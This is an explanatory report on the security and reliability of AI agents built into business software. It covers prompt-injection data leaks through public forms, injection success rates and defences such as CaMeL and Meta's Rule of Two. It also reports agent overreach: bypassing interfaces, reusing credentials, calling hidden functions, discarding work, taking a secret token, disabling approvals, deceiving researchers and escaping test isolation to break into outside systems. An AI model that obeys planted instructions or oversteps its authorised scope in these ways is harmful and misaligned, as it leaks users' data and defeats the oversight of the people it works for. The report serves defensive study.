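Salesforce had already blocked an attack through the same public form a year before SalesBleed. Noma Security reported that earlier attack, ForcedLeak, in July 2025, and Salesforce responded on 8 September by making Agentforce send data only to approved web addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. SalesBleed bypassed that filter. Between the two attacks, Capsule Security found that public forms could make both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot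 Studio leak data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that both companies patched those flaws.

The repair to ForcedLeak dealt with the third condition but not the first two. 三村 describes the address filter as one layer of defence that does not prevent prompt injection itself. Poireault quotes Zenity's warning that any agent which reads outsiders' records, displays links or images and can query sensitive data "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

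New features can also create new ways to get data out. Two of the three that the ReLeak researchers found relied on Copilot's ability to write documents and run code. The third, which uses images, is much older. Zenity traces it to Johann Rehberger's demonstration against a Bing agent in June 2023. Vendors therefore have to keep the old routes closed and check every new feature for new ones.

Cato argues that Copilot could not reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. It concludes that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products, but the sequence of cases supports its conclusion fairly well.

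Microsoft has mostly responded to the individual flaws. It has fixed each one on its own servers, told customers they don't need to do anything, and, after EchoLeak, said that attackers had not reached sensitive user data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported. This approach is defensible because a repair on the server protects every customer at once, and researchers seem to have found these flaws before criminals did. But it depends on researchers continuing to find flaws first, and SalesBleed stayed open for 11 weeks after Zenity reported it.

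### How often injections succeed

Model providers also train models to resist injection, and they publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time in one test. The rate rose to 33.6% when the attacker had ten attempts and 63% when the attacker had a hundred.

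If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is much lower, at 63%, so attacks probably failed almost every time in some test scenarios and succeeded easily in others. A vendor would want to know which kind of scenario its own product resembles.

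How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so these rates may be out of date. They also come from general agents, and an embedded agent that reads page structure and calls a few functions might resist attacks better.

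For a public form, the relevant figure is the attacker's success rate over repeated attempts. An attacker can submit a hundred sales enquiries with almost no effort, and in SalesBleed each stored lead could be read several times. Even against a model that resists 99.9% of attempts, an attacker with a thousand independent tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Several research groups have therefore tried to design agents that remain safe when the model is fooled.

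### Fixing the plan before reading

In one design, the agent plans its steps before it reads any text from outsiders, and the vendor's software permits only those steps. For the hotel receipt, the steps might be to read the receipt, create a claim and attach the file. If the receipt contains an instruction to look up the user's bank details, the software blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

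Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple defence in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. The model chose which functions the task needed, and the software withheld the rest. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 58% to 7%. The agent completed 73% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% without the defence. A separate defence that scanned incoming text for planted instructions cut successful attacks to 8%, but the agent then completed only 41% of ordinary tasks.

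The simple version still leaves some attacks possible, however, because in 17% of the test cases the functions needed for the real task were enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that has to email a receipt to an accountant needs the email function, and an attacker could exploit this by putting text in the receipt that makes the agent change the address.

A fixed plan also works badly when the agent must read something to find out what to do next. The agent would ignore a malicious message, but also a genuine correction, such as the manager's new budget limit in OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task.

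### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL closes the gap with the changed address by controlling what goes into each step as well as which steps run. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. If the Lisbon user asks the agent to send the latest hotel receipt to the company's accountant, CaMeL works like this:

1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: get the latest receipt, find the accountant's address in the company directory, send the file there.
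2. An ordinary program interpreter runs those steps. The first model never sees the contents of the receipt.
3. If a step has to extract something from untrusted text, such as the date of the stay, a second model does it. That model can't call any functions.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each function call, the interpreter compares those labels with rules written in ordinary code. It blocks a call that breaks a rule or asks the user to approve it.

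The labels carry over when the program combines values. If S(v) is the set of sources for a value v, then a value computed from a and b has the sources

S(f(a, b)) = S(a) ∪ S(b).

If the receipt gives a new email address for the accountant and the program uses it, the address's label will list the receipt as a source. A rule that recipients must come from the user or the company directory will then stop the email. The rule works no matter how persuasive the receipt is, because no model decides whether to apply it.

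On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much model input and output, which matters to a vendor worried about cost and delay.

CaMeL doesn't protect the user from false content. If a dishonest hotel prints €1,520 on the receipt instead of €1,250, CaMeL will correctly label the amount "receipt", and the rules will allow it into the claim because amounts are supposed to come from receipts. Somebody also has to write the rules, which should be easier for a vendor that knows its own functions.

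### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler test in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties unless a person supervises it:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it covers making changes as well as sending data out. The rule therefore also applies to an injection that makes the agent alter a bank account without sending any data out.

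The Lisbon agent has all three properties whenever it files an outsider's receipt. The vendor could ask the user to approve each claim, or split the work between two sessions. The first, with no access to the account, would read the receipt and return an amount, a currency and a date. The second would use those values to file the claim without seeing the receipt's text. The values must have strict formats, because if the first session can return a free-text "description", that field can carry the attacker's paragraph to the second.

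Meta's proposal doesn't measure how many fewer tasks agents complete under the rule. For many products the drawback will mostly be extra approvals, which people may stop reading carefully. Limiting an agent to two of the three properties also doesn't always make it safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things or communicate externally, but has no access to private data, could still follow a stranger's instruction to delete things. The rule is probably most useful early in a product's design, when a vendor can still decide to keep two functions apart.

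### Closing the outgoing routes

The vendor can also attack the third condition more thoroughly than by repairing one route at a time. Instead of listing forbidden destinations, it can block all outgoing traffic from the agent and permit a few specific exceptions. For the expenses product, that could mean:

- The agent's answers contain no images from outside the product, and the product builds every link itself.
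- Documents the agent creates contain no links that another program will open automatically.
- Any code the agent runs has no network connection.
- Emails and messages go only to recipients chosen by the user or held in the company directory.

The vendor has to run these rules outside the model and test them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Copilot's documented block on outgoing traffic from its code environment failed. To test the rules, the vendor can reuse the fictional records it plants to find accidental leaks, and have testers try to extract them whenever the agent gains a feature.

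How much a fix reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the product, and the published fixes for SalesBleed and ReLeak include no figures on this. An expenses agent loses little if it can't show outside images. A sales agent that writes to new customers has to contact strangers, so its vendor must rely more on limiting what data it can read.

An agent can also leak data through the product's ordinary features. If the hotel can see comments on the receipts it submits, the agent can send it the user's bank details by writing them in a comment, without contacting any outside server. The vendor therefore has to treat every field that an outsider can read as a possible route for leaking data, including fields it built long before it added an agent.

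## Does the agent work equally well in every language?

Agents generally complete fewer tasks in other languages than in English, and in some tests they also behave less safely. Faulty translations in the tests caused part of the gap that was first measured, so the real gap is smaller. The published tests cover general agents and models that call functions, so they are more useful for identifying which failures a vendor should look for than for predicting how often those failures will happen.

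### Where language enters

Language enters the agent's work in five places: the user's request, the interface, the stored records, the functions with the values they accept, and the messages a supervisor reads. The Lisbon user writes in Portuguese, but the hotel receipt may be in German, the functions are probably in English, and the person who checks the agent's work may be in Dublin. A mismatch between any two of these can cause an error, as these hypothetical cases show:

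| Mismatch | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Request and interface | The user asks for "ajudas de custo" (a daily allowance), the form offers "Per diem" and "Allowance", and the agent picks the wrong one |
| Request and records | The agent searches for a hotel in "Munique", misses the one stored under "München" and creates a duplicate |
| Request and function | The agent passes "comboio" to a function that accepts only "train" |
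| Request and supervisor's messages | The user asks for a draft only, and the English summary leaves that out |
| Interface and records | The screen shows "Alojamento" but the database stores "Lodging", so a search for the visible word fails |
| Interface and function | The form shows 03/04/2026 for 3 April, and the function reads it as 4 March |
| Interface and supervisor's messages | The log says the agent clicked "Submeter", and the supervisor can't tell whether that saved the claim or filed it |
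| Records and function | A stored amount of "1.250,00" reaches a function that treats the point as a decimal mark |
| Records and supervisor's messages | The supervisor can't read the German receipt, so can't check the summary against it |
| Function and supervisor's messages | The log shows 1.250, meaning one and a quarter, and a Portuguese supervisor reads it as 1,250 |

Someone filling in the form by hand sees only the interface, which the vendor has usually translated. The agent also works with the functions and raw records underneath, where the vendor may never have considered other languages.

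### The first broad measurement

The *MAPS* benchmark (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, first released in May 2025 and later updated) translates 805 tasks from four English benchmarks into eleven languages. It leaves the websites, code and tools in English, as they are for many users outside English-speaking countries.

Language had a large effect on two of the four benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, an agent running OpenAI's o1 solved 47.4% of tasks in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages. On a security benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent running GPT-5-mini rose from 32.7% to 47.3%. Language had little effect on the other two, where performance fell by 0.1 points on mathematics with GPT-4 and by 1.3 points on software repair with GPT-4.1.

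Hofman and colleagues found that the gap grew with the share of the input that was not in English. Mathematics problems are largely formulas and software tasks are largely code, while GAIA tasks are mostly prose. Four benchmarks are weak evidence of a trend, but a further test supports it. The agent that lost 12 points on GAIA lost almost nothing when given the mathematics problems. The researchers also ran all four benchmarks on GPT-5-mini, and the gaps on GAIA and the security test remained, at 10 and 14.6 points.

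An expense claim probably falls somewhere in between. The form has fixed fields, but requests, comments and receipts contain a lot of ordinary language.

### What newer tests and models changed

Part of the GAIA gap came from translation errors. One task asked for a three-letter country code, and the correct answer was CUB, for Cuba. The translation software had turned the answer into the Arabic word for a lion cub, so an agent that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

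For *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists correct the tasks in five languages. The scores of three newer models rose by between 10.9 and 32.7 points. The researchers work for LILT, which sells translation services, so they have an interest in showing that human review matters, but mistakes like the lion cub are hard to dispute. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved after the corrections.

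| Language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.7% | 73.9% | 79.4% |
| German | 63.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Korean | 62.4% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| Hindi | 60.0% | 63.6% | 62.4% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 58.2% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Arabic | 47.3% | 52.1% | 49.1% |

With 165 tasks per language, a gap of three points could easily be chance, but Opus 4.6's 16-point gap in Portuguese is much less likely to be. The model with the best English score also had the largest gap in every language, so a vendor can't use English results to choose a model for Portuguese-speaking users.

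*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in ten languages on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Even with three attempts at each task, every agent did worse in other languages than in English. The gap was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for a smaller Qwen model. The researchers attributed 55% of the overall gap to the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading errors. If the same split applied to Opus 4.7, its own failures would account for about five of its nine points.

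The agents also read more and changed less when they worked in languages other than English. Linguists traced the most serious cases of agents doing too much to missing grammatical cues in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian. These languages often don't mark nouns as singular or plural, so a request to delete one draft can look like a request to delete all of them. An expenses product's agent should ask which drafts the user means before it deletes anything.

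*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 23 languages, not including Portuguese, and translated the tools and records as well as the requests. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3% of tasks in high-resource languages such as English and French, which have plenty of training text, and 44.8% in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Tamil. All five models did worse in the low-resource languages, so translating the whole product doesn't remove the gap.

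Agents also cost more to run in low-resource languages. On the same service tasks, such as ordering food, the models processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as much input as in English, in about the same number of turns. On shopping tasks they needed up to 1.7 times as many turns, possibly because catalogue searches found no match and the agent had to reword them.

Newer models score higher in every language, but a gap between languages remains. Even stronger models are now available, and a vendor would have to test them to know whether the gap has narrowed further.

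### The right function with the wrong value

A study of function calls comes closer to how an embedded agent works. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, gave models a request and several functions to choose from. They translated the request into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a language spoken in Nigeria, but left the functions in English. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, list the resulting error rates:

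| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues made a second version of each request, translating everything except the English values the function needed. Errors fell sharply, and some models did as well as they had in English. In Chinese and Hindi, the models had mostly understood the request and chosen the right function, but then copied a word from the request into a field that required English.

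With Igbo requests, by contrast, the models rarely copied Igbo words into the fields, but they misunderstood more of the requests. A vendor needs to know which kind of error its agent makes, because stricter fields won't help an agent that has misunderstood the user.

The grading counted a synonym as an error, as would a product that expects an exact cost-centre code, though a more tolerant product might have accepted it. These models are also no longer the newest, and training may reduce the problem. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on examples) removed a large share of such errors.

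The language of the function descriptions also affects how often the agent succeeds. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success fell from 68% when all descriptions were in English to 55% when they mixed five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language. A vendor should therefore avoid leaving its function descriptions partly translated.

### How €1.250,00 becomes 1.25

In Portuguese notation, the point in €1.250,00 separates the thousands and the comma marks the decimals. Software that follows English conventions does the opposite. It removes the comma as a thousands separator and treats the point as the decimal mark:

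"1.250,00" → "1.25000" → 1.25

The claim is now a thousand times too small. The same rule makes smaller amounts a hundred times too large, because a taxi fare of "12,50" loses its comma and becomes 1250. The software would probably reject an amount of a million or more, such as "1.000.000,00", because it would still contain two points without the comma. The errors most likely to get through are therefore in ordinary expenses.

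Dates cause a similar problem. A function that takes the month first will reject 25/04/2026 but accept 03/04/2026, meant as 3 April, as 4 March. It would silently misread 132 dates a year. These are the dates with a day number of 12 or lower, except the 12 where the day and month numbers match, such as 5 May. Currency symbols can be ambiguous too, since several countries use "$" and several use "kr".

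The checks on the amount differ a lot in what they catch:

| Check | Does it catch the 1.25? |
|---|---|
| The agent rereads the field | No, because it finds the value it meant to enter |
| The agent compares the claim with the receipt | Only if it reads the receipt by Portuguese conventions; otherwise it makes the same mistake twice |
| The software compares the claim with the card payment | Yes, if the bank supplies the amount in a fixed format |
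| The product sets a plausible range for each type of expense | Yes for a €1.25 flight, but not for a wrong amount that looks normal |
| The software formats the saved amount in Portuguese and compares it with what the user typed | Yes, because "1,25" doesn't match "1.250,00" |
| The user reads the agent's confirmation | Only if the amount comes from the saved record |

The last check can fail even when the user reads carefully. The agent may copy the amount from the conversation and write "Submeti o seu pedido de 1.250,00 €" ("I submitted your claim for €1,250.00"). The sentence is in perfect Portuguese and shows the right figure, but the database holds 1.25. To prevent this, the vendor's software, rather than the agent, should insert the saved amount into the message. The user would then see "1,25 €" and have a good chance of noticing the error.

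Fluency is weak evidence that the agent has completed the task. In high-resource languages, GPT-5.6 Terra kept to the user's language in 98.8% of Kuang and colleagues' runs but completed only 45.3% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues trained their linguists to resist "fluency bias", the assumption that well-written text is also correct, but busy employees using the agent have not had that training.

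Benchmark scores probably miss most of these errors. Kuang and colleagues kept dates and codes identical in every language so that the tests would still run, and Caciolai and colleagues left timestamps unchanged. Liu and colleagues say that mapping date formats and units to the same function value still needs research. Vendors therefore have to measure these errors in their own products.

### Safety outcomes in different languages

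An agent can also become more willing to help with harmful requests when the language changes. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested this in October 2026 with 296 harmful requests, ten models and seven languages. Each request pointed to a web page. The researchers recorded whether the model called the function that fetches the page, which they call tool admission, and then whether its answer gave harmful help. They varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately:

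- **Request:** average tool admission rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other six languages, and it rose for every model.
- **Page:** translating only the page produced no consistent increase in harmful answers.
- **Answer:** when four commercial models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%.

A general tendency to call functions more often does not fully explain the rise in tool admission. In one comparison, the four commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and another language, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in the other language.

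A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. When four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of the harmless answers checked by the researchers were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or produced nothing usable. If a vendor counts these failures as refusals, its agent will look safer than it is, and a more capable model might give harmful help with the same requests.

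These models are older, and fetching web pages differs from filing expenses. Automated graders supplied most of the labels, but measuring tool admission required no grader because the researchers could see whether the model had called the function. If an expenses vendor has checked in English whether its agent refuses to file an invented receipt, it should repeat the check in Portuguese.

### The joint government tests

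Government AI safety institutes have also tested agents in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on whether test results change with the language. A third exercise extended the testing to agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's page *International joint testing exercise*.

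*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a planted instruction or an easy way to leak something, such as a password in a file of posts to publish.

The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. Overall, behavior was slightly safer in English, but only because of the larger model. The institutes found no consistent ranking of languages across the risks. Each model ran only once per language, and two percentage points amounted to about three tasks, so these results are much weaker evidence of a language gap than those of Nawal and colleagues.

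In the exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. A vendor could cause the same fault in a live product by translating a category on the form but not in the function.

Automated grading was also unreliable. Two other models graded the runs, and people who knew the languages graded them independently. The better model's grades differed from the human grades on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other model's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models' grades were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both models were stricter than the human graders. In one case, a model's assessment mentioned that the agent had started a harmful task but still classified the run as an "outright refusal".

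Automated grading can work better when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. Caciolai and colleagues removed English-only examples from their grader's instructions and tested it on runs that people had labelled. The grader's agreement with those labels stayed above 0.88 in every language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A grader can check a saved amount against a correct answer, but judging whether an agent acted safely is harder.

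### Translating first or fixing the format

A vendor could translate every request into English before the agent sees it. When Hofman and colleagues did this, the GAIA score rose from 35.8% to 42%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.3% to 40.4%. Each change closed about half the gap with English. Some of the translated tasks were already faulty, so the method might do better with real requests.

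Luo and colleagues also found that translating first reduced errors in Chinese and Hindi but introduced new ones when the translation changed a value's exact wording. For Igbo, it helped little and sometimes made results worse. In the expenses product, translation might turn the cost centre "Vendas Lisboa" into "Lisbon Sales", which matches no record. If the vendor translates requests, its software should keep names, codes and amounts unchanged during translation.

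Fixing the format of function values is a better first step, because it addresses the cause that Luo and colleagues isolated. Simply telling the model to pass values in English worked inconsistently, so the function itself should enforce the format. For the Lisbon claim it could accept:

- the amount as a whole number of cents, 125000
- the currency as the code EUR
- the date as 2026-04-03
- the cost centre as an identifier from a list the product supplies

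The model still has to convert "1.250,00" into 125000, and it could send 125 instead. The vendor can avoid this by having ordinary code read the amount according to the user's regional settings, and by asking the user when an amount is ambiguous. "1.250" could mean 1250 or 1.25, especially on a foreign receipt.

Some values should stay as free text in the reader's language. Kuang and colleagues sorted text into three groups when they translated their benchmark, and a vendor could sort its fields the same way. Codes and dates stay unchanged, shared names get one translation throughout the product, and ordinary prose can vary. The claim's description is ordinary prose, so it should stay in Portuguese if the manager who reads it is in Lisbon.

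### Testing each language before release

The vendor should run the same tasks in every language it plans to support and check the saved records, not the agent's messages. The tasks should include local amounts and dates, receipts in a second language, and requests the agent ought to refuse.

The vendor also has to test its translations. On 40 tasks that Kuang and colleagues adapted into Chinese, translating each field separately left broken references in 20%. Their full process, with consistent names, automated checks and human review, cut that to 2.5% but used more than three times as much model processing. Kim and colleagues first ran simple checks for missing numbers and wrong languages, then had linguists review every task. Fixing a mismatch between question and answer changed one model's result in 68% of cases, while fixing awkward style changed it in 41%. A vendor with a small budget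 should therefore have reviewers check that each task still works before they polish the wording.

The number of tests needed depends on the highest failure rate the vendor can accept. If n independent tests all succeed, the vendor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar claims is below about 3/n, because at that rate all n tests would succeed only about 5% of the time. With 300 varied claims, the limit is about 1%. Testing six languages with 300 claims each would take 1,800 claims, and the vendor should repeat the tests when it changes the model. Software can check most of the results because the correct record is known in advance.

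If the agent fails its tests in one language, such as Portuguese, the vendor could still let it explain the form and prepare drafts in that language, but leave filing the claim to the user until the agent passes.

### Supervisors who can read the conversation

Some errors will still get past the tests, so someone has to be able to recognise them in live use. A supervisor who reads only English can check that a claim is for €1,250, but can't tell from a Portuguese conversation whether the user asked for a draft. Machine translation helps with routine cases, but it may repeat the agent's misreading, especially if the agent and the translator use the same model.

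The vendor or customer therefore needs people who read each supported language, at least to investigate complaints and review a regular sample of runs. These people should also check the automated reviewer against their own judgments in each language, since the joint tests found that model judges were least reliable in some of the languages with less training text. Approval requests should reach the user in their own language, but agents sometimes switch languages. Kuang and colleagues found that 91.2% of these switches were to English, often in a short remark just before a function call.

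Full staffing may be too expensive for a small vendor with users in twenty languages. Such a vendor could reasonably offer filing and payments only in the languages it can supervise, and limit the agent to answering questions in the others.

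## When does an agent exceed the task it was given?

An agent can understand a request correctly and still carry it out in a way the user never agreed to. Suppose the Lisbon user asks the agent to file a train fare, and the product rejects the claim because the team has reached its monthly travel limit. The user manages the team and can change that limit, so the agent raises it and files the claim. The amount is right and no outsider interfered, but the user never asked the agent to raise the limit.

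This is overreach: the agent uses means or access outside what its task authorised, with no attacker involved. Two other failures can look similar.

| Example | Did the task authorise the action? | Did an attacker cause it? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent files the fare with two digits swapped | Yes | No | Mistake |
| Text in a receipt makes the agent change the user's bank account | No | Yes | Prompt injection |
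| The agent raises the travel limit so that the claim goes through | No | No | Overreach |

The remedies differ too. Comparing the claim with the receipt catches the swapped digits, and keeping strangers' text away from the agent prevents the injection, but neither stops the agent from raising the limit.

A task usually authorises much less than the session permits, and users rarely spell out what it authorises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a workable standard for serious cases: behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Some incidents involve more than one failure. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was mistaken about what the deletion would affect, and it also exceeded its task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything.

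### A form error and a hidden value

A harder case is an agent that gets stuck on a broken form. The claim form requires a cost centre, but the dropdown shows an error instead of a list. The agent looks through application data that the page holds but doesn't display, finds a code and enters it.

There is a decent argument that it is fine for the agent to enter the code, since the code may belong to the user's own department and a colleague who knew it would type it in. The argument is stronger for an embedded agent that reads page structure, because the vendor lets it read hidden elements.

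The agent often can't tell whether the product is malfunctioning or enforcing a rule. The list may have failed to load, or the product may be withholding it because the user can no longer charge that department. In the second case, the agent bypasses a restriction if it uses the hidden code.

The task allows the agent to read the code if the vendor provided a way to do so, but to use it only if the error was a fault. When the agent can't tell whether it was, it should show the user the error and ask. An agent that searches the browser's storage or calls an internal function the vendor never offered it has exceeded the task whether or not the error was a fault, even if the code is correct.

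GPT-5.5 went further in one run of the *OSWORLD 2.0* hotel task with the drifting pop-up. It had to select a suite and stop before entering the user's personal details. After trouble with the pop-up and some unresponsive buttons, it searched the site's code, found an internal function and called it with the browser's logged-in session. It then built the checkout address by hand and got full marks. Yuan and colleagues object more to the agent using what it found to change the booking directly than to its reading the code. In a real product, the controls it skipped could include a spending limit.

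### What agents did in 216 benchmark runs

Yuan and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Claude Opus 4.7 on each of the 108 tasks. The agents extracted hidden application state in 30 runs (14%) and bypassed the visible interface in 72 (33%). The table gives the number of runs for each model. A run can appear in several rows, so the rows don't add up to the totals.

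| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted hidden state, total | 16 | 14 |
| Read hidden browser data | 14 | 14 |
| Read an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| Bypassed the interface, total | 27 | 45 |
| Changed the computer's system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced applications to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Called hidden functions | 6 | 3 |
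| Reused session credentials | 7 | 5 |

Opus 4.7 has the higher bypass total mainly because it often changed the system environment, which an agent confined to one product usually can't do. The last three rows are more relevant to an embedded agent. They cover at most 19 runs by GPT-5.5 and nine by Opus 4.7, or 13% of all runs.

These counts measure how often the agents left the visible route, not how often they did damage. In a separate analysis, the same researchers count "task-consistent workarounds" as successfully handling an obstacle. The agents also had little reason to avoid shortcuts, because their route didn't affect the score.

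For some tasks, the researchers also checked for harmful side effects, such as leaked credentials, damaged documents or wider permissions for a user. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a healthcare project and upload the code to GitLab, a code-hosting service. It opened a file containing credentials and dismissed them as "not relevant". Later it saw a key written into the code and uploaded the file without removing the key. The run got full marks for the task but failed the safety check. By the definition above, this was closer to a careless mistake than to overreach, since the user had asked for the upload.

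The other case was overreach by GPT-5.5, which had to add an animated logo to a presentation in LibreOffice, an office suite. When the program became unstable, the agent issued a command to close every LibreOffice window, and did so five times during the run. LibreOffice then offered to recover the presentation, but the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed the choice when prompted. Nobody had authorised it to discard recoverable work, and the command could have closed the user's other documents too. An embedded agent could do something similar by clicking through a warning about unsaved changes.

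### What changed in later models

OpenAI published several comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lower scores are better on all of them.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use safety benchmark | An unintended consequence, in tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Simulated workplaces | An outcome such as an unauthorised payment or message | 18.8% | 3.4% |
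| Authorised target | An attack on a system outside the assigned target | 48% | 0% |
| Warnings | An attempt to get around an access error or policy restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI also ran Anthropic's models on the first test, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%, Opus 5 scored 11.5% and Fable 5 scored 18.3%. Every model ran without the protections that products normally add, and an automated reviewer lowered the scores of both OpenAI models. The ranking deserves some caution because OpenAI designed the test and trained the model that did best on it. The tasks were chosen to cause trouble, so Astra's 2.4% is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

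The workplace test most closely resembles an embedded agent's job. Its agents worked in email, messaging, project management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Unauthorised transactions were the most common failure, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra.

The authorised-target test is much narrower. OpenAI gave the models security exercises that were extremely hard or impossible, placed another copy of the answer in a system outside the assigned target, and counted how often a model attacked that system. The test ran without production safeguards. Astra attacked neither of the two planted systems, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't show that it respects every boundary.

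In the warnings test, which is the closest to the form error, Astra still looked for a way around the barrier in about a fifth of runs, although most of the situations were low-stakes. The UK AI Security Institute also gave Astra simulated security exercises whose instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs.

For the last row of the table, OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. In one, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper, switched on all the actions available to it and turned off approval for individual actions. Such cases were rare, but at the same rate, a vendor whose agent handled a million tasks a month would see about 600.

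Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates of this awareness in its own scenarios and concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in them was not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI had planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model scored below its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. A vendor should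 therefore repeat its own overreach tests whenever the model provider offers an update, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which may behave differently from the model in the table.

### Agents under test that reached live systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using fewer safeguards than in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately on isolated computers without internet access. Instead, they communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, and the agents were largely looking for answers to their test.

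Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. One OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders of the company's security response in early July didn't understand what this meant.

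India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed more cases on 15 October, after several model providers told it that their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents read personal data and confidential business records, and CERT-In said they had "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing*, 2026). CERT-In did not name the providers or the organisations.

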